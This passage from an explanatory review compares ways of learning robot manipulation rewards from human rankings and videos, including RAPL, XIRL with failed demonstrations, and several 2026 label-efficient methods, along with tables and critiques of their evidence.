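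RAPL's reward led to success about 70% of the time at *group* and 65% at *clutter*, again close to the results with the judge's formula. None of the other rewards led to success much more than 10% of the time. The table shows the rank correlation between most of the rewards and the judge's formula over 100 videos. The last column uses a Kuka arm, which did not appear in RAPL's training videos.

| Source of the reward | Group | Clutter | Group, Kuka arm |
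|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Network trained directly on the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, adapted to the scene | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet features | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The direct network had been competitive in X-MAGICAL but failed here. Maps of which image regions affected its output showed that it relied heavily on the arm and background, while RAPL's encoder relied on the objects and the goal. Doubling the direct network's rankings to 300 helped only slightly. RAPL still succeeded about 58% of the time with 50 rankings and 45% with 25.

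### Should a preference carry over to another body?

RAPL's reward also worked for robot bodies absent from the ranked videos. The researchers trained the encoder on the short stick, then used it to teach the gripper *avoid* and the medium stick *group*. They also trained it on the Franka arm and used it to teach the Kuka. In each case, the robot did about as well as one trained with the judge's formula, while robots trained with the other learned rewards barely succeeded.

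The medium stick succeeded at *group* about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick, even though the rankings came from the short stick's videos. The medium stick is better at keeping objects together because it is longer, so the reward had not encoded the short stick's difficulty in doing this.

But a preference can be right for one body and wrong for another. A person might rank videos of scooping up all five pens highest, which would mislead a robot with a gripper. The rankings record which run was better, but not whether the reason had to do with the body. These experiments could not expose the problem, because the judge applied the same formula to every body. They also included no rankings of human hand videos. They tested transfer only between robots, and a Franka and a Kuka are both arms with grippers.

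The simulated judge makes the tests easier in other ways. Its judgements are always consistent, and the formula that ranked the videos also defined success. The researchers used this formula to choose videos with an even spread of quality, which they could not have done without knowing the true reward.

### A cup, a fork and a bag of chips

Tian and colleagues then worked with a real end user and a real Franka arm on three tasks. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to lift a bag of chips by its edges, and to take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

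For each task, the robot first learned to copy 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing it, including some the user disliked. The user then ranked the robot's own videos in 20 sets of three. RAPL built a reward from those rankings and used it to label 200 more comparisons automatically. *Direct preference optimization* then used these comparisons to adjust the robot's policy, making the preferred movement in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, which required no trial and error by the robot.

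For each task, the user graded the result as good or bad in 15 random set-ups, and the figures are the share graded good. Where the table gives zero rankings, the comparisons came from a reward with a self-supervised encoder.

| Source of the comparisons | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copying only) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The user directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
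| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Directly trained reward network | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Directly trained reward network | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cycle-consistency encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MVP encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Tian and colleagues claim a fivefold saving in human labels by comparing RAPL's 20 rankings with the user's 100 direct ones. RAPL matched the direct labels on the cup and the bag but not on the fork. With 15 trials, a gap of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. No one tested whether fewer than 100 direct labels would have been enough. Counting labels may also overstate the saving. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs, so if the 100 direct labels were pairs, the user judged up to 200 videos for them and up to 60 for RAPL, which is about a threefold saving.

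The cup and fork tasks are the best evidence that human judgement captures something self-supervised encoders miss. But on the bag task, the cycle-consistency encoder did as well as the user's direct labels and nearly as well as RAPL.

The user's preference about the bag, that it be held by its edges, also concerned something the camera could see. Holding the edges is a proxy for not crushing the chips, and video rankings would still not capture whether the gripper pinched the edge too hard.

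### When some demonstrations fail

Learning from rankings can also make use of failed runs, which XIRL cannot handle. Mattson and colleagues worked out why, using the original sweeping task with three blocks. They added increasing amounts of random movement to policies that could do the task, then collected 200 runs for each of three bodies, spread evenly over the number of blocks delivered. They used the resulting rewards to teach the held-out medium stick.

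Failed runs harm XIRL in two ways. First, they distort the goal embedding, which XIRL computes by averaging the embeddings of every video's last frame. Suppose an ideal encoder counted the blocks in the zone, and equal numbers of videos ended with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blocks there. The goal embedding would be 1.5 blocks. Before scaling, XIRL's reward would then be −0.25 for one or two blocks and −2.25 for all three, so the robot would earn more by leaving the job unfinished.

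The second is the alignment. Cycle-consistency tends to match the end of one video with the end of another, so it can train the encoder to represent a failed ending as similar to a successful one. Mattson and colleagues isolated this effect by computing XIRL's goal from images of known successes. The robot still couldn't get a single block close to the zone. In a plot of one failed run, XIRL's reward rose sharply towards the end.

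They then tried three ways of using human feedback on the mixed videos, with labels simulated from the true reward:

- **Preferences.** A network learned a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of runs.
- **Triplets.** An encoder learned from ranked triplets as in RAPL, but with straight-line distance in place of optimal transport and XIRL's goal-distance reward. Training drew 128,000 triplets.
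- **Quality buckets.** The simulated judge rated about 600 runs and sorted them into 18 groups of similar quality. XIRL's alignment then compared runs only within a group, so it never matched a complete failure with a success.

The middle column shows how often each reward put two unseen medium-stick runs in the right order.

| Reward | Pairs in the right order | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
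| XIRL, successful videos only | 84% | Pushed in all three blocks quickly |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 75% | Almost nothing |
| Preferences | 85% | Much better than mixed XIRL, but clearly below XIRL on successes |
| Quality buckets | 71% | Slightly worse than preferences |
| Triplets | 67% | Little, about the same as a goal classifier |

None of the methods matched XIRL trained only on good demonstrations. The preference reward had the best ranking accuracy, but it resembled the true reward, which stays flat between deliveries, and it added little for a third block. With this reward, the robot learned to push in as many blocks as it could at once. The buckets ranked runs less accurately than mixed XIRL, but the robot learned far more with them, so ranking accuracy over whole runs is a poor guide to how well a robot will learn from a reward. Errors at a few critical moments can ruin learning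 while hardly affecting the ranking.

Buckets seem efficient, since 600 ratings take much less work than 5,000 comparisons. But the same ratings could be used to remove the failures and train XIRL on the rest, which Mattson and colleagues did not try.

Triplets' failure is surprising, given RAPL's success. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed data or the simpler distance caused it. The reward formula could also be the cause. Triplets train distances between whole videos, but a goal-distance reward needs single frames to move steadily closer to the goal. RAPL, by contrast, uses the same kind of matching in training and when computing the reward.

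### Getting by with fewer labels

Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings for one real task. At that rate, the 20 rankings that RAPL uses would take a tenth of a day per task, which is fine for a few tasks but not for a household robot with hundreds. Several papers from 2026 try to reduce this labelling time.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spreads a few preference labels over thousands of unlabelled videos. Its method, VOTP, uses optimal transport to match whole clips with one another. Suppose a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2. The transport plan sends 0.4 of the weight from clip 1 to a new clip A and 0.1 to a new clip B, and sends 0.1 from clip 2 to A and 0.4 to B. The evidence that A is better than B is $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. The maximum is 0.25,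 so the preference for A has a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the labelled pairs and keeps only the clear preferences.

On a real Sawyer arm, VOTP lifted a banana in 80% of ten attempts using 5 human labels, and opened a drawer in 70% of ten attempts using 10 labels. Learning from the labels alone succeeded 50% of the time on both tasks. These results measure only whether the robot succeeded, not how it did the task. VOTP also keeps its video encoder frozen, so the labels can't restore details the encoder has dropped. RAPL uses its rankings solely to restore such details.

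Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, generate preference labels without human judges. They score each stretch of a robot's run with ORCA, which measures how far the robot has advanced through an expert's video in the right order, and prefer the stretch that advanced more. Unlike optimal transport, ORCA takes order into account, and comparing each stretch with several expert videos avoids penalising a valid alternative. But the labels again measure progress, so two runs that advance equally far count as equal even if a person would strongly prefer one of them, unless the difference affects the distance to the expert's frames.

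Another approach is to reuse preferences from earlier tasks. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a recogniser on labelled tasks and uses it to label demonstrations of new ones. In simulation, the recogniser was right 96.4% of the time, and robots followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The preferences are mostly two-way choices from a list fixed in advance, so the recogniser can't detect a requirement missing from that list.

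*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and transfers preferences to new tasks and robot bodies with no new labels. It learns from states and actions instead of video. It encodes the difference between two runs, matches these differences across old and new tasks by optimal transport, and gives less weight to matches that look unfamiliar. In simulation, it did as well as or better than methods trained with human labels on the new task.

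This assumes that people want similar things across related tasks, such as efficient movement and stable handling of objects. That is often true, but the exceptions are the cases where how the task is done matters most. If a robot has learned to take the shortest path with empty cups, its unlabelled runs on a new task won't show that it should take a detour with a full one.
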